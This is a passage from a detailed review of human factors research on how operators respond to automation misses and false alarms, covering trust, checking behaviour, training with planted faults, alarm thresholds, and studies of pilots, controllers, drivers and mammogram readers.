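Stephen Rice and Jason McCarley tested the role of conspicuousness in 2011. Like Dixon and colleagues, they found that false alarms lowered both compliance and reliance, while misses lowered only reliance. The difference shrank when the aid did not present its false alarms as explicit messages. In a 2009 experiment, Rice had found that false alarms mainly lowered compliance and misses mainly lowered reliance, but each also somewhat lowered the other kind of dependence. That pattern fits a mixture of general and function-specific trust better than it fits either one alone.

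Wiczorek and colleagues proposed that reliance itself might be the explanation. People may be more afraid of missing a real problem than of reacting to a false alarm. Any doubt about the automation would then make them unwilling to trust its silence, but they would still be willing to act on its alarms. This would produce the same lopsided result even if people noticed both kinds of error equally well.

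### Changing false alarms while misses stay nearly constant

The experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues comes closest to isolating the effect of false alarms. Sixty students viewed blurred images, each for two seconds, that contained nine digits. They decided whether the digits included a 3, which stood for a threat. Before each image, a red cue indicated a threat or a green cue indicated none. The students also did blocks of trials without cues, which showed how readily they reported a threat without help. After every trial, they learned whether they had been right.

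In two of the four groups, green cues were right 90% of the time. Red cues were right 75% of the time in one of these groups and 95% in the other. Half of the images contained a 3, so we can calculate the errors per 100 images. The less accurate aid gave about 15 false alarms and missed about 4 threats, while the more accurate one gave about 2 false alarms and missed about 5 threats. The two groups therefore had almost the same number of misses, and their green cues were about equally reliable.

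Students who got few false alarms relied on the green cue and were less willing to report a threat after seeing it. Those who got many false alarms did not rely on it. They were as ready to report a threat after a green cue as with no cue, even though the green cue was right nine times in ten. The other two groups tested the reverse effect. Compliance did not change noticeably when the accuracy of green cues changed and that of red cues stayed at 90%.

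False alarms can thus weaken trust in an all-clear even when the all-clear is no less reliable. This happened here even though both kinds of cue were equally visible and feedback revealed every error, which counts against the simplest version of the conspicuousness explanation. But adding false alarms without removing misses also makes the detector worse overall, and people may have trusted it less for that reason.

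An operator who distrusts a green cue does not necessarily watch more closely. These students had no other task, and the image appeared in front of them whether or not they trusted the aid. The experiment measured how readily they reported a threat. Someone who reports threats more readily will catch more of the ones the aid missed, but will also report more that don't exist. The extra scepticism didn't help overall, either. An operator who simply followed the less accurate cues would have reached a sensitivity of 1.93, while the groups with aids of that quality reached only 1.64 in their first block with cues and 1.46 in their second.

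Wiczorek and Meyer, in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, measured checking more directly. Their 72 students had a similar task, but after seeing an image for one second they could give up two points to see it again for three seconds. They gained ten points for a correct answer and lost ten for a wrong one, so a second look was worthwhile if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than ten percentage points.

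Two of the three aids are relevant here. Both gave all-clears that were right 80% of the time, but 80% of one aid's alarms were right and only 60% of the other's. Half the students believed they were screening for cancer with an alarm system, and the other half believed they were sorting two types of tissue with a decision aid. Users of the aid with more false alarms checked more than anyone else in the cancer version, after both alarms and all-clears, but less than anyone else in the tissue version. The task description made little difference to how much users of the other aids checked.

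The same false alarms thus went with the most checking in one setting and the least in the other. Wiczorek and Meyer advised caution in interpreting this, and each combination of aid and description had only about twelve students. The test for a separate pattern in all-clears was not statistically significant. Overall, students did check all-clears more often than alarms, even with an aid whose alarms and all-clears were equally trustworthy, which supports the idea that people are especially reluctant to miss something.

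A 2010 experiment by Gérard and Manzey seems to support the same conclusion. According to Schuler, compliance fell by about a quarter when the share of correct alarms dropped from 90% to 70%, and reliance fell by the same amount when the share of correct silences dropped only from 98% to 93%. Gérard and Manzey concluded that people are more sensitive to misses. The two changes look more alike when measured by errors, though, since the share of wrong alarms rose from 10% to 30% and the share of wrong silences from 2% to 7%, at least tripling in each case.

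Gérard and Manzey changed these percentages by changing how often faults occurred. When faults were more common, silence was less trustworthy and a smaller share of alarms were false. Reliance therefore fell as the share of false alarms fell, so false alarms can't have caused the drop.

Schuler used the same method in an experiment with 125 students, who steered a moving target with a joystick and searched drone images for human figures. They could see only one display at a time, so checking the images meant leaving the tracking task. The five groups differed only in the number of threats. In every group, the aid detected 80% of threats and gave a false alarm in 40% of the trials without a threat.

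| Trials with a threat | Alarms that were right | Silences that were right | Silences checked in trials 1–25 | Silences checked in trials 76–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 96% | 50% | 33% |
| 20% | 33% | 92% | 53% | 37% |
| 30% | 46% | 87% | 81% | 66% |
| 40% | 57% | 82% | 53% | 31% |
| 50% | 67% | 75% | 66% | 55% |

The first group was among those that checked least when the alarm was silent, even though more than four out of five of its alarms were false. If false alarms produced a strong general distrust, this group should have checked the most. Schuler concluded that people adapted to alarms and to silence separately, in line with Meyer's theory. The experiment cannot prove this, because alarms became more trustworthy from one group to the next as silence became less trustworthy, and the pattern across groups is irregular.

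Every group had a steady supply of false alarms, between 20 and 36 in 100 trials, but as the session went on they all checked less often when the system was silent. This was sensible, since people lost about four points on average by leaving the tracking task to check, and a correct decision about a threat earned at most five.

Schuler also pooled the results of 22 earlier studies in which people had two tasks. For every ten-point rise in negative predictive value (the probability that nothing is wrong when the alarm is silent), people checked about nine percentage points less during silence. However, only two of the articles reported such checks, and the analysis compared behaviour during silence only with the accuracy of silence, so it could not show whether false alarms had an additional effect.

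### The missing comparison

None of these experiments answers the question directly. Dixon and colleagues gave one group only misses and the other only false alarms. In the flight simulations, false alarms rose as misses fell. Wiczorek and colleagues kept misses nearly constant, but their participants had nothing else to look at. To find out whether false alarms make operators more watchful, an experimenter would have to give everyone the same faults and misses, vary only the false alarms, and count how many of the missed faults people caught while doing other work.

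The MATB gauges would suit this well. Every participant would have automation that reported 14 of the 16 faults in each ten-minute block. In each block, one group would get no false alarms, a second would get two, and a third would get 14. A fourth group could hear 14 tones unrelated to the gauges, to separate the effect of interruption from that of distrust. Participants would get no feedback about the faults they overlooked. An eye tracker would show whether any benefit came from looking at the gauges after a false alarm or from looking at them more often at other times.

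Occasional false alarms cannot help much by prompting operators to look at the gauges. Suppose an operator checks the gauges only when an alarm sounds, and there is one false alarm an hour. A missed fault that stays visible for 10 seconds has about a 1 in 360 chance of being visible when the false alarm sounds, and one that stays visible for 90 seconds has about a 1 in 40 chance. Any real benefit would have to come from a lasting change in how the operator behaves while the alarm is silent. Meyer's theory rules out this effect, and the experiments have found it only in some conditions.

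Even if false alarms did have that effect, operators might lose more by responding less to alarms. Where the operator has to act on each alarm, the earlier formula for the share of faults caught needs one more term. With C as the share of correct alarms that the operator acts on,

Share of all faults caught = H × C + (1 − H) × D

In the earlier calculation, automation with a hit rate of 87.5% and an operator who caught 33% of the missed faults together caught about 92% of all faults. Suppose adding false alarms raised the operator's share of missed faults to 82%, the best figure from the 1993 experiment. The gain would disappear if the operator acted on fewer than 93% of correct alarms. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, students in the false-alarm group happened to act on 93% of correct alarms, although their aid gave false alarms far more often than the occasional ones considered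 here.

Professionals also show this loss of compliance. Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020) tested 122 airport security screeners on simulated X-ray images with help from an explosives detector. The screeners complied less when a smaller share of the detector's alarms was correct.

False alarms would be most likely to be worthwhile with automation that misses many faults. With a hit rate of 56.25%, the same improvement in the operator's detection of missed faults would be worth having as long as the operator still acted on at least 62% of correct alarms. However, the designer of such a system could usually do better by lowering its alarm threshold, which would also remove some of the misses.

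## Does meeting a missed fault make people more careful afterwards?

Operators who discover a miss learn that their automation can overlook faults, which they wouldn't learn from a false alarm. Human factors researchers often describe a first-failure effect, in which people perform worst the first time automation fails and better at later failures. If the effect is real, operators may need to experience a miss or two before they can reliably catch one, and being warned about misses may not replace that experience.

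### Two misses in training

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared people who had experienced an aid missing faults with people who had only heard that it might. Twenty-four engineering students worked with the life-support simulation described earlier, in which an aid raises the alarm and diagnoses each fault. The researchers excluded one student who did not follow the procedure. Students could open the hidden readings at any time, including while the aid was silent. They also had to record one reading every minute and click on an icon that appeared at unpredictable times.

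On the first day, the students spent four hours learning to find and repair faults by hand. On the second, they trained with the aid for an hour, during which ten faults occurred. The researchers told everyone that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. The aid reported all ten faults for about half the students and missed two for the others. To make sure that the students in the second group noticed the misses, the researchers had them record every fault, and every 20 minutes the experimenter told them how well they had done.

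The students then took a 100-minute test with 14 faults. The aid reported the first nine, missed the tenth, reported the next two, missed the thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last. Students made an omission error if they did not switch on the alarm mode themselves before a reading such as oxygen went far outside its permitted range.

| | Warned only | Warned, and met two misses |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid was silent | 14.4 | 19.1 |
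| Failed to act on the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Failed to act on the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |

The percentages for the first missed fault appear to represent 8 of 10 students in the warned group and 2 of 11 in the experienced group. With so few people, the true figures could lie between about 44% and 97% for the warned group and between 2% and 52% for the experienced group. Still, a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in a hundred times. The difference also affects how many faults the operator and the aid catch together. When an aid reports 12 of 14 faults, an operator who catches 20% of the rest brings the total to 89%, and one who catches 82% brings it to 97%.

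By the second missed fault, the warned students did as well as the experienced ones. Those who overlooked the first fault presumably discovered it late, since a leak or a blocked valve doesn't repair itself, and they seem to have learned as much from that one discovery as the experienced students had from their training. Practice could also have contributed, because no comparison group went through the first twelve faults without a miss. But the experienced students failed equally often on both missed faults, which suggests that the second was not simply easier to spot.

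Checking more readings may not be the main reason for the experienced students' improvement. They opened about a third more readings while the aid was silent, but this difference only just reached statistical significance. Bahner and colleagues also found no significant difference in checking between the students who caught the first missed fault and those who overlooked it. In training with the aid, every fault that the warned-only students met had begun with an alarm, so some of them may have seen odd readings in the test and waited for the aid to confirm that something was wrong. The experienced students had already dealt with faults that came without an alarm.

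### A lesson about one function

Students who had experienced missed faults checked the aid's diagnoses no more thoroughly than the others did. Both groups opened about 60% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis. When the aid finally gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of the students followed it, with almost equal numbers from each group. The first group had learned to distrust the absence of an alarm, but they still trusted the aid's diagnoses.

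Conversely, an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper found that people who met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more carefully but did not open more readings when the aid was silent. Similarly, in a later experiment that tested 45 people a week after their training, those who had trained with an aid that missed faults were very prone to accept a wrong diagnosis.

These results fit Meyer's idea that operators form separate opinions of alarms and silence. Bahner and colleagues consider this a good sign because it shows that people can match their trust to the part of the system that has failed. But it also means that a training course has to include every kind of failure operators should be ready for.

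The limit is less of a problem for a simple miss-only monitor, which gives no diagnoses. It could matter to someone who supervises several monitors, because a miss by the fuel monitor might not prompt them to check the engine. However, in *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment*, people divided their attention almost equally among three displays of unequal reliability. People may distinguish between the functions of one aid more readily than between several similar displays.

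### Evidence against a general first-failure effect

Encountering missed faults does not always make people more careful. In the 1993 gauge experiment, participants whose automation had a constant hit rate encountered missed faults in every ten-minute block. They caught some of these faults, but the share they caught stayed low for two hours. In Thackray and Touchstone's radar experiment, all 20 students with an aid caught the first conflict it missed, but only 15 caught the second. In another experiment, 85 people monitoring automated aircraft functions reacted more slowly to a failure that followed another than to the one before it, perhaps because the earlier failure was still occupying them.

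Habit may also keep operators from adjusting well after a fault. Youmans and Ohlsson, in *Training Produces Suboptimal Adaptation to Redundant Instrument Failure*, describe two experiments using a simulated machine with backup instruments. When an instrument failed, operators needed to switch their attention to the backup, but prior training led them to adapt less well than they could have.

Some of these differences have plausible explanations. The radar students were watching closely from the start, so they had little to learn from a first miss. Participants monitoring the gauges never found out which faults they had overlooked. Bahner and colleagues made sure that students heard about the misses in training, and the faults in their test got worse until someone dealt with them. Perhaps people become more careful only when they learn that they themselves have overlooked something.

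One result counts against that explanation. When Singh and colleagues told participants in a gauge experiment how well they were performing, the participants did not catch more of the automation's failures. People may learn less from a general score than from hearing about a particular fault, but nobody seems to have compared the two using the same task.

### Trust recovers, but checking may stay high

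If a failure makes people more careful, the benefit might fade as their trust returns. Manzey and colleagues tested this in the larger of their two experiments, using the same life-support simulation. The failures were wrong diagnoses, not misses, and participants found out because the warning light stayed red after a wrong repair.

All 88 students saw a wrong diagnosis at the end, and half had also seen one at the start. In each half, some students saw 5 correct diagnoses before the final wrong one and others saw 20.

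| Students who followed the final wrong diagnosis | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Overall, 20% of the students who had not met an earlier failure followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 5% of those who had. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) had already reported the same experiment, so the two papers should count as one piece of evidence.

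A long run of correct diagnoses did not make people significantly more likely to follow a wrong one. The students with no earlier failure did slightly better after 20 correct diagnoses than after 5. This fits poorly with the theory of learned carelessness, which predicts that people get more careless the longer nothing goes wrong.

In the groups that saw 20 correct diagnoses, an early failure lowered trust sharply. Trust was still low after the next five correct diagnoses. It then rose slowly over ten more but never reached the level of the group that had seen no failure. Manzey and colleagues estimated that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for a wrong one. A second failure lowered trust again, but by less.

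Students who had met an early failure, however, kept checking the aid more than the others did for the full two hours. They opened 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify later diagnoses, compared with 92.0% for the others. People can apparently regain their trust in an aid without giving up the habit of checking it. According to slides from the US National Academies, the correlation between trust and actual dependence on automation is often low, so researchers should not use one to measure the other. Researchers who relied on a trust questionnaire after those two hours might have concluded that the effect of the failure was wearing off, even though the students' behaviour had hardly changed.

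How far this applies to misses is uncertain, because an alarm prompts people to check a diagnosis, which takes only a few clicks, but nothing prompts them to check the gauges when no alarm sounds. Two hours is also too short to show how long the effect lasts. It could be gone within weeks if trust recovers simply with time, but if trust recovers with each correct alarm, and the monitor gives one a month, recovery would take well over a year.

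The size of any improvement depends on how badly people do at a first failure, and there is no reliable figure for that either. In the smaller experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 18 of 42 students with an aid (43%) followed its first wrong diagnosis. Only one of 14 students working by hand misdiagnosed the same fault, so the fault was not hard to identify. In other experiments with a similar simulation, between 20% and 74% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis.

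### An aid that vanishes and an aid that is wrong

When automation first fails, a miss may do less harm than bad advice. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) gave people several trials with a perfect decision aid for an environmental control system. Then, without warning, the aid either disappeared or gave incorrect advice. A control group had no aid.

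While it worked, the aid made diagnosis faster and more accurate and reduced workload. Its failure partly reversed these benefits, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than missing advice did. People whose aid disappeared took longer to diagnose faults and were modestly less accurate. The researchers attributed this to complacency.

Because both groups were equally unprepared, the comparison is fairer than earlier ones, in which people had expected one kind of error more than the other. But missing advice is easier to notice than a missed fault. Someone who knows there is a fault and is waiting for a diagnosis can see that none has appeared, whereas a monitor that misses a fault stays silent, just as it does when everything is working. A miss could therefore do much more harm than a missing diagnosis. Each person also met only one failure, so the experiment does not show what they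 would have learned from it.

### Remedies that reveal misses

More practice alone is unlikely to help. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concluded that simple practice cannot overcome complacency. Both groups of life-support students had the same amount of training, but one met two missed faults in an hour and received feedback about them. Adding such faults and feedback costs little where operators already train on a simulator.

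The same method could continue on the job. Airport security services test baggage screeners by inserting an image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag and telling them afterwards that it was a test. For a miss-only monitor, software could simulate a fault and keep the alarm silent.

Such tests measure the share of the automation's missed faults that the operator catches, which operators and their employers otherwise can't know. If an operator catches a third of 50 planted faults, the true share is probably within 13 percentage points of that. It could take decades for the automation to miss 50 real faults.

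Planted faults also give operators more to find. In the earlier calculation about glances, an operator who considered an overlooked fault as bad as 20 glances would do best never to look at the gauges when there were two unreported faults every ten minutes. If five planted faults are added, and overlooking one is equally bad for the operator, the best strategy is to look about every 12 seconds, which catches 57% of both planted and real faults. The operator then makes about 51 glances to catch 1.1 real faults, or roughly 44 glances for each. The employer gains only if an uncaught real fault does more harm than the work neglected during 44 glances. That is clearly the case in aviation but might not be in a warehouse.

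Planted faults do not measure the monitor's hit rate, because testers deliberately hide them from it. Suppose a monitor reports 14 of 16 real faults, and an operator who notices every fault also sees five planted ones. Unless feedback identifies the planted faults, the monitor's hit rate will seem to the operator to be 14 of 21, or 67%, instead of 87.5%.

Testers who plant only obvious faults will also overestimate how many real misses an operator catches. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's scores for teaching videos without knowing which scores the researchers had falsified. They caught 44% of the planted errors overall and 40% of the false negatives, and objected to 10% of the correct scores. They caught 55% of the largest errors but only 29% of the smallest. They revised 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right, so they often noticed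 a problem without changing their rating. The experiment did not test whether meeting planted errors makes people more careful.

Some designers plant errors to teach. In the classroom system described in *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), children build chatbots. If a child's settings are vague or inconsistent, the system rewrites the chatbot's answers so that they still sound fluent but are materially wrong. It stops once the settings improve. Children with the weakest designs therefore see the most errors, much as the gauge experiments gave a manual block to participants who were catching too few faults. But the system gives no sign that it has altered an answer, and children can't learn from an error they never recognise.

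Adults have similar trouble. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an AI agent doing programming tasks. Its work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes silently defective. When participants missed a silent defect, they were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, some never produced the evidence that would have exposed the defect, and some had the evidence but misread it. In an earlier study with 12 people, participants realised only in retrospect that they had accepted plausible work without examining it properly. People like these need to be shown which check would have found the defect, as well as told that they missed it.

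### Returning to manual control

In the gauge experiments, ten minutes of manual monitoring improved later detection, but during those minutes a person working alone catches fewer faults than a person with good automation.

If the automation detects 87.5% of faults and the operator catches 33% of those it misses, together they catch about 14.7 of the 16 faults in a ten-minute block. An operator working by hand at 70% catches 11.2, so about 3.5 more faults are missed in a manual block. If the operator afterwards catches 82% of the automation's misses, the best figure from 1993, about one more fault is caught in each later block, and the improvement has to last 35 minutes to make up for the faults missed in the manual block. If the operator improves only to 55%, it has to last 79 minutes. The experiment that Singh and colleagues describe followed people for 40 minutes after the manual block,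 so it can't show whether a smaller improvement would last long enough to do so.

Handing the gauges back to the operator for ten minutes is worthwhile when the automation is poor. With a hit rate of 56.25%, operator and computer together catch about 11.3 faults in a block, hardly more than the operator alone, so few extra faults would be missed during those ten minutes. If the handover raised the operator's detection of faults the automation misses from 33% to 82%, the two together would catch 3.4 more faults in every later block.

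In those experiments the automation was off during the manual block, so nobody learned what it would have missed. It would be better to leave it running with its alarms hidden, then compare its log with the operator's reports to identify the faults that the operator found and the automation missed.

This also corrects the bias in the apparent hit rate, because with hidden alarms operators learn only of the faults they find themselves. If the operator finds a share D of all faults, whatever the automation does, then

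Estimated hit rate = (H × D) ÷ D = H

Here H is the true hit rate, and D cancels out. An operator's inattention makes the estimate less precise but doesn't inflate it. The formula overestimates H if the faults that are hard for the automation to detect are also hard for people, because both then miss the same ones.

The main difficulty is collecting enough faults for a precise estimate. Estimating a hit rate of 87.5% to within five percentage points takes about 170 faults found by hand. That would take two and a half hours of manual monitoring at the laboratory's fault rate, but more than four and a half years of continuous monitoring at one fault a week. A real control room would therefore need to use recordings of past faults instead.

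### Remedies that warn of misses

Stating the hit rate takes almost no effort once someone has measured it. The warning given to the life-support students contained no number, so a precise figure might have worked better. In the 2004 experiment by Dixon and Wickens, people who were told roughly how reliable their aid would be gave fairly accurate ratings of it afterwards.

An accurate opinion of the automation may not make someone watch more closely. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports that people often underestimate imperfect automation, so telling them the truth could make them relax. Suppose an operator considers an overlooked fault as bad as 60 glances and believes that the monitor leaves seven faults unreported every ten minutes. The operator's best strategy is then to look about every 5 seconds, which catches 86% of them. If the operator learns that there are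 only two, the best strategy is to look about every 14 seconds, which catches half. Every ten minutes, the change saves 75 glances but catches 0.7 fewer faults. This is an improvement by the operator's own standards, but it would disappoint an employer who wanted more vigilance.

A hit rate also means little to someone who doesn't know how common faults are. It would be more useful to tell operators to expect about two unreported faults this week, but few organisations know enough to make that estimate.

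Wickens, Clegg and colleagues recommend that decision aids show when their output is less certain. An alarm can do this with two thresholds, turning on a red light for strong evidence of a fault and an amber light for weaker evidence. The amber light shows the operator when to look, which a general warning does not.

The table shows the drawbacks of this for an example with 1,000 ten-second windows and 16 faults. The example uses a very good detector that follows the bell-curve model with a d′ of 4.25. The strict threshold makes the detector almost miss-only. The table compares this setting with a single alarm at a lower threshold and with red and amber lights set at the two thresholds.

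| | Strict alarm | Lower threshold | Red and amber lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults with no signal | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| False signals | 1.0 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| Share of signals that are right | 94% | 62% | Red 94%, amber 15% |

Each change cuts the number of silent faults to about a fifth. The amber light comes on about ten times in a session of nearly three hours, and the operator usually finds nothing wrong. But the red light still means what it did before, so the operator has no reason to respond to it more slowly. With a single lower threshold, more than a third of all alarms are false, and the operator can't tell which ones.

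Lowering the threshold is still worthwhile if operators act on enough of the correct alarms. If they catch 33% of the faults that give no signal, whichever threshold is used, the single alarm with the lower threshold is better as long as they act on at least 93% of correct alarms. If they already catch 82% of those faults, perhaps after training with planted misses, they would need to act on at least 98%. Lowering the threshold therefore helps most where operators have stopped checking.

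Few designers could build a detector good enough to produce these figures. With a d′ of 2, a monitor strict enough to be nearly free of false alarms catches only 16% of faults. Adding an amber light at the neutral threshold would bring the total to 84%, but the light would come on about once a minute and be right 7% of the time. Even a good detector will miss a fault if its sensor has failed or if its designers did not anticipate that kind of fault. In those cases the evidence never reaches the amber threshold, and the operator has to find the fault in the raw data.

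## Do professionals and users of AI detection tools show the same pattern?

Most participants in these experiments were students working with simplified or invented machinery. Professionals might check an automated aid more carefully, because they have years of practice and may have to answer for a mistake that hurts someone. They might also check less, because they have learned over the years that checking seldom turns anything up. Researchers have studied how pilots, air traffic controllers, drivers and radiologists respond when an aid misses something. Nearly all the aids these people use at work also give false alarms, so the studies mostly show how people respond to misses, not the effect of having no false alarms.

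### Pilots and air traffic controllers

Singh, Molloy and colleagues (1998) found that pilots tested on the MATB gauges did about as badly as students, but the MATB only loosely resembles a cockpit. In a more realistic task, Galster and Parasuraman (2001) had pilots qualified to fly on instruments use a flight simulator with an engine-alert system, which watches the engine readings and displays a message when one goes wrong. The pilots were worse at detecting engine malfunctions with the system than when they monitored the engine themselves. Real engine-alert systems can also give false warnings.

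An autopilot creates a related problem because it can hold an aircraft steady while a fault develops. In *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight*, 20 airline pilots flew a moving simulator in which ice gradually built up or one engine gradually failed. Each pilot met both problems twice, once while flying by hand and once on autopilot, with other scenarios in between as distractions. They noticed the ice slightly sooner when flying by hand, but the difference was of borderline statistical significance, and the engine failure showed no significant difference. A moderate effect could have gone undetected with only 20 pilots, but the results don't suggest that professional pilots become nearly as inattentive on autopilot as the 1993 participants were to their gauges.

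The main evidence on air traffic controllers is Metzger and Parasuraman's experiment, whose eye-movement results came up earlier. When the aid worked reliably, controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload. When it was imperfect, they were worse at detecting a particular conflict than without any aid. The conflict was the same in both cases, so a difference in difficulty cannot explain the result, but one conflict is a small sample of what controllers deal with.

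*Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance* (Rovira and Parasuraman, 2007) compared aids that mostly missed conflicts with aids that mostly gave false alarms. Some aircraft in the controllers' airspace chose their own routes and were no longer the controllers' responsibility. Controllers performed significantly worse on the main task with imperfect automation than with reliable automation. Performance tended to be worse with misses than with false alarms, but this trend was only marginal. Controllers also felt more confident of managing without the aid when it was imperfect.

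A later article by the same two researchers (2010) is especially useful because one of its aids was truly miss-only. In *Separation Management*, a 2012 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues calculated the error rates and effects of imperfect aids in 12 studies. In three of those studies, people with relevant experience used miss-only aids. The table shows how much better they performed with the aid than without it, in standard deviations.

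| Users | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Improvement with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helicopter pilots | 70% | 0% | 0.00 on one measure, 0.97 on another |
| Certified air traffic controllers | 67% | 0% | 0.07 |
| Experienced drivers | 89% | 0% | 1.69 |

Only the drivers' improvement was statistically significant. None of the three groups did worse with a miss-only aid than with no aid, although the pilots' figure of 0.00 is an estimate from incomplete data. The students in Dixon and colleagues' experiment had mixed results by the same calculation (−1.01 on one measure and 0.37 on another), and neither was significant.

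These figures combine the faults the aid reported with those it missed, so they don't show how many of the missed faults people caught. Suppose controllers working alone catch 90% of conflicts. With an aid that reports two-thirds of conflicts, they would still catch 90% overall if they acted on every alert and found 70% of the rest. The aid would appear to have no effect, even though the controllers had become worse at finding the conflicts it missed.

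The controllers did better with an aid that reported every conflict but was wrong in a quarter of its alerts, a statistically significant improvement of 0.49. Dixon and colleagues found the reverse with students, for whom false alarms were more harmful than misses. But the students' aid was far worse, with false alarms on 80% of the fault-free trials. The controllers' result also doesn't show that false alarms kept them watchful, because their aid left no missed conflicts for them to catch.

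The Conflict Probe that US controllers use in their real work has nearly the opposite pattern of errors. It looks up to 20 minutes ahead for aircraft that may come too close together. Rein and colleagues report that controllers generally think it gives too many false or nuisance alerts. It missed so few conflicts entirely that engineers testing it counted late warnings as misses too. A separate system, Conflict Alert, looks only two or three minutes ahead, so a controller who relies too much on the absence of a probe alert may still get a warning, but with less time to act.

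### Drivers of partly automated cars

A partly automated car steers and controls its own speed while the driver supervises. The car may prompt the driver to take over when it detects that it has reached a limit. If it fails to detect a hazard, it carries on as usual, which researchers call a silent failure. Real systems can also give false alarms, braking or sounding a warning for no good reason.

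A missing alert is harder to interpret in a car than on a gauge. A car that detects a pedestrian may slow down without alerting the driver, so a driver who sees the pedestrian has to judge whether the car is about to brake or has missed the danger. Waiting to find out is reasonable if the car nearly always brakes, but at 50 km/h the car travels 14 metres during a one-second wait.

In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator experiment, drivers responded to hazards later when the car was driving than when they drove themselves, which left them less time to avoid a collision. When driving themselves, most acted before a hazard had fully developed. Downes (2025), in *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*, describes a simulator study by the psychologists George Nasser and Ben Morrison, in which people using automation recognised hazards more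 slowly than people driving manually. Those using automation also overestimated how aware they were of the situation and how ready they were to respond.

Looking at the road is also not enough to prevent a crash. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) describes three experiments in which 106 people drove on a test track. After 30 minutes of highly reliable automation, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the automation did not respond. The researchers had explicitly told some drivers what the system could not do, and reminders to supervise it kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object. In an analysis of 76 drivers in this situation, only those with high trust in the automation crashed, and requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no difference.

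This resembles the experiment in which people overlooked faulty gauges displayed on top of the target they were tracking, but the explanation is probably different. A garbage bag or a stationary car in the lane is hard to miss. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* attributes the crashes to what drivers expected the car to do, which kept them from understanding that they had to act even though they saw the object. Some may also have thought the bag was harmless to drive over. If the paper's explanation is right, a system that checks only where drivers are looking won't prevent such crashes.

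Two simulator experiments with 45 people tested whether drivers' behavior changes with repeated use. Each person made five 25-minute trips through a city over about two weeks. The car monitored their gaze and warned them if they looked away for too long. In one experiment, the car handled every situation until the last trip. In the other, it reached five known limits on every trip and asked the driver to take over each time. Near the end of the last trip in both experiments, the car failed to react to a low speed limit and a construction barrier, and gave no warning.

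| | No takeover requests beforehand | Five takeover requests on every trip |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 22 | 23 |
| Did not act until past the speed-limit sign | 19 | 15 |
| Came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, or collided | 8 | 4 |
| Collided | 2 | 1 |

Drivers who had received takeover requests reacted significantly sooner. They also trusted the car less and looked at the instrument display more often. There were too few collisions and near-collisions to compare with confidence.

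The researchers had thought that takeover requests might teach drivers that the car has limits, or might convince them that it will always request help when it needs it. These drivers showed no sign of the second effect, which is the main worry about automation whose alarms are always right. But they had to take control at every request, which gave them regular practice, much like the manual blocks that improved monitoring in the gauge experiments. The researchers ran the two experiments months apart and did not assign people to them at random, so differences between the groups might also have contributed.

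Attention can also decline within a single trip. In an experiment with 60 licensed drivers, a simulated car drove itself along a foggy road for 40 minutes, and the driver had to press a button whenever a car at a junction stuck out into the lane. *Operators fail to find, correct automated vehicle mistakes* (Electronics360, 2019) reports that accuracy fell by 7% to 21% over the drive, with most of the decline after the first ten minutes. Drivers did worse when cars appeared every two seconds instead of every four, and when they could not predict which side of the road to watch, so the researchers attributed the decline to overload rather than boredom.

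This decline may have little to do with relying on automation. The automated car never reported any of these hazards, so the absence of a warning gave drivers no information, and they knew that finding the hazards was their job. Each car they had to judge was visible for only a third of a second, and just over 5% were dangerous. Drivers also became less likely to report safe cars by mistake, which suggests that they missed some hazards because they had grown more reluctant to press the button. Without a group driving by hand, the experiment can't show how much automation added to the ordinary difficulty of watching for rare events.

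Some silent failures are easy to notice. In one experiment, a simulated car stopped steering properly without warning. Every driver eventually noticed and responded, but those doing another visual task took longer to take over and left their lane more often. As a car drifts out of its lane, the failure becomes more obvious until the driver acts, whereas a driver approaching a barrier gets no such sign that the automation has missed it.

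### Computer aids for reading mammograms

Breast screening is a particularly clear example of how the absence of a warning can look like a sign that nothing is wrong. Specialists called readers examine X-ray images of healthy women's breasts and decide whom to recall for further tests. From the late 1990s, computer-aided detection software marked features that might be cancer. Readers were supposed to study the images before looking at the marks, so that the software could draw attention to a cancer they had overlooked but could not make them overlook one. Under that procedure, the absence of a mark should not have affected their decisions.

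Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of Incorrect Computer-aided Detection (CAD) Output on Human Decision-making in Mammography*, found the same pattern among professionals who read mammograms. Twenty readers examined 60 sets of mammograms with the software's output. Thirty sets contained a cancer, and the researchers chose them so that the software was wrong about half of these cancers, far more than in ordinary use. Another 19 readers later examined the same mammograms without the software.

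Readers without the software found 46% of the cancers it had left unmarked, compared with 21% for readers who used it. These cancers were hard to find even for unaided readers, but the absence of marks appears to have more than halved the chance of detection.

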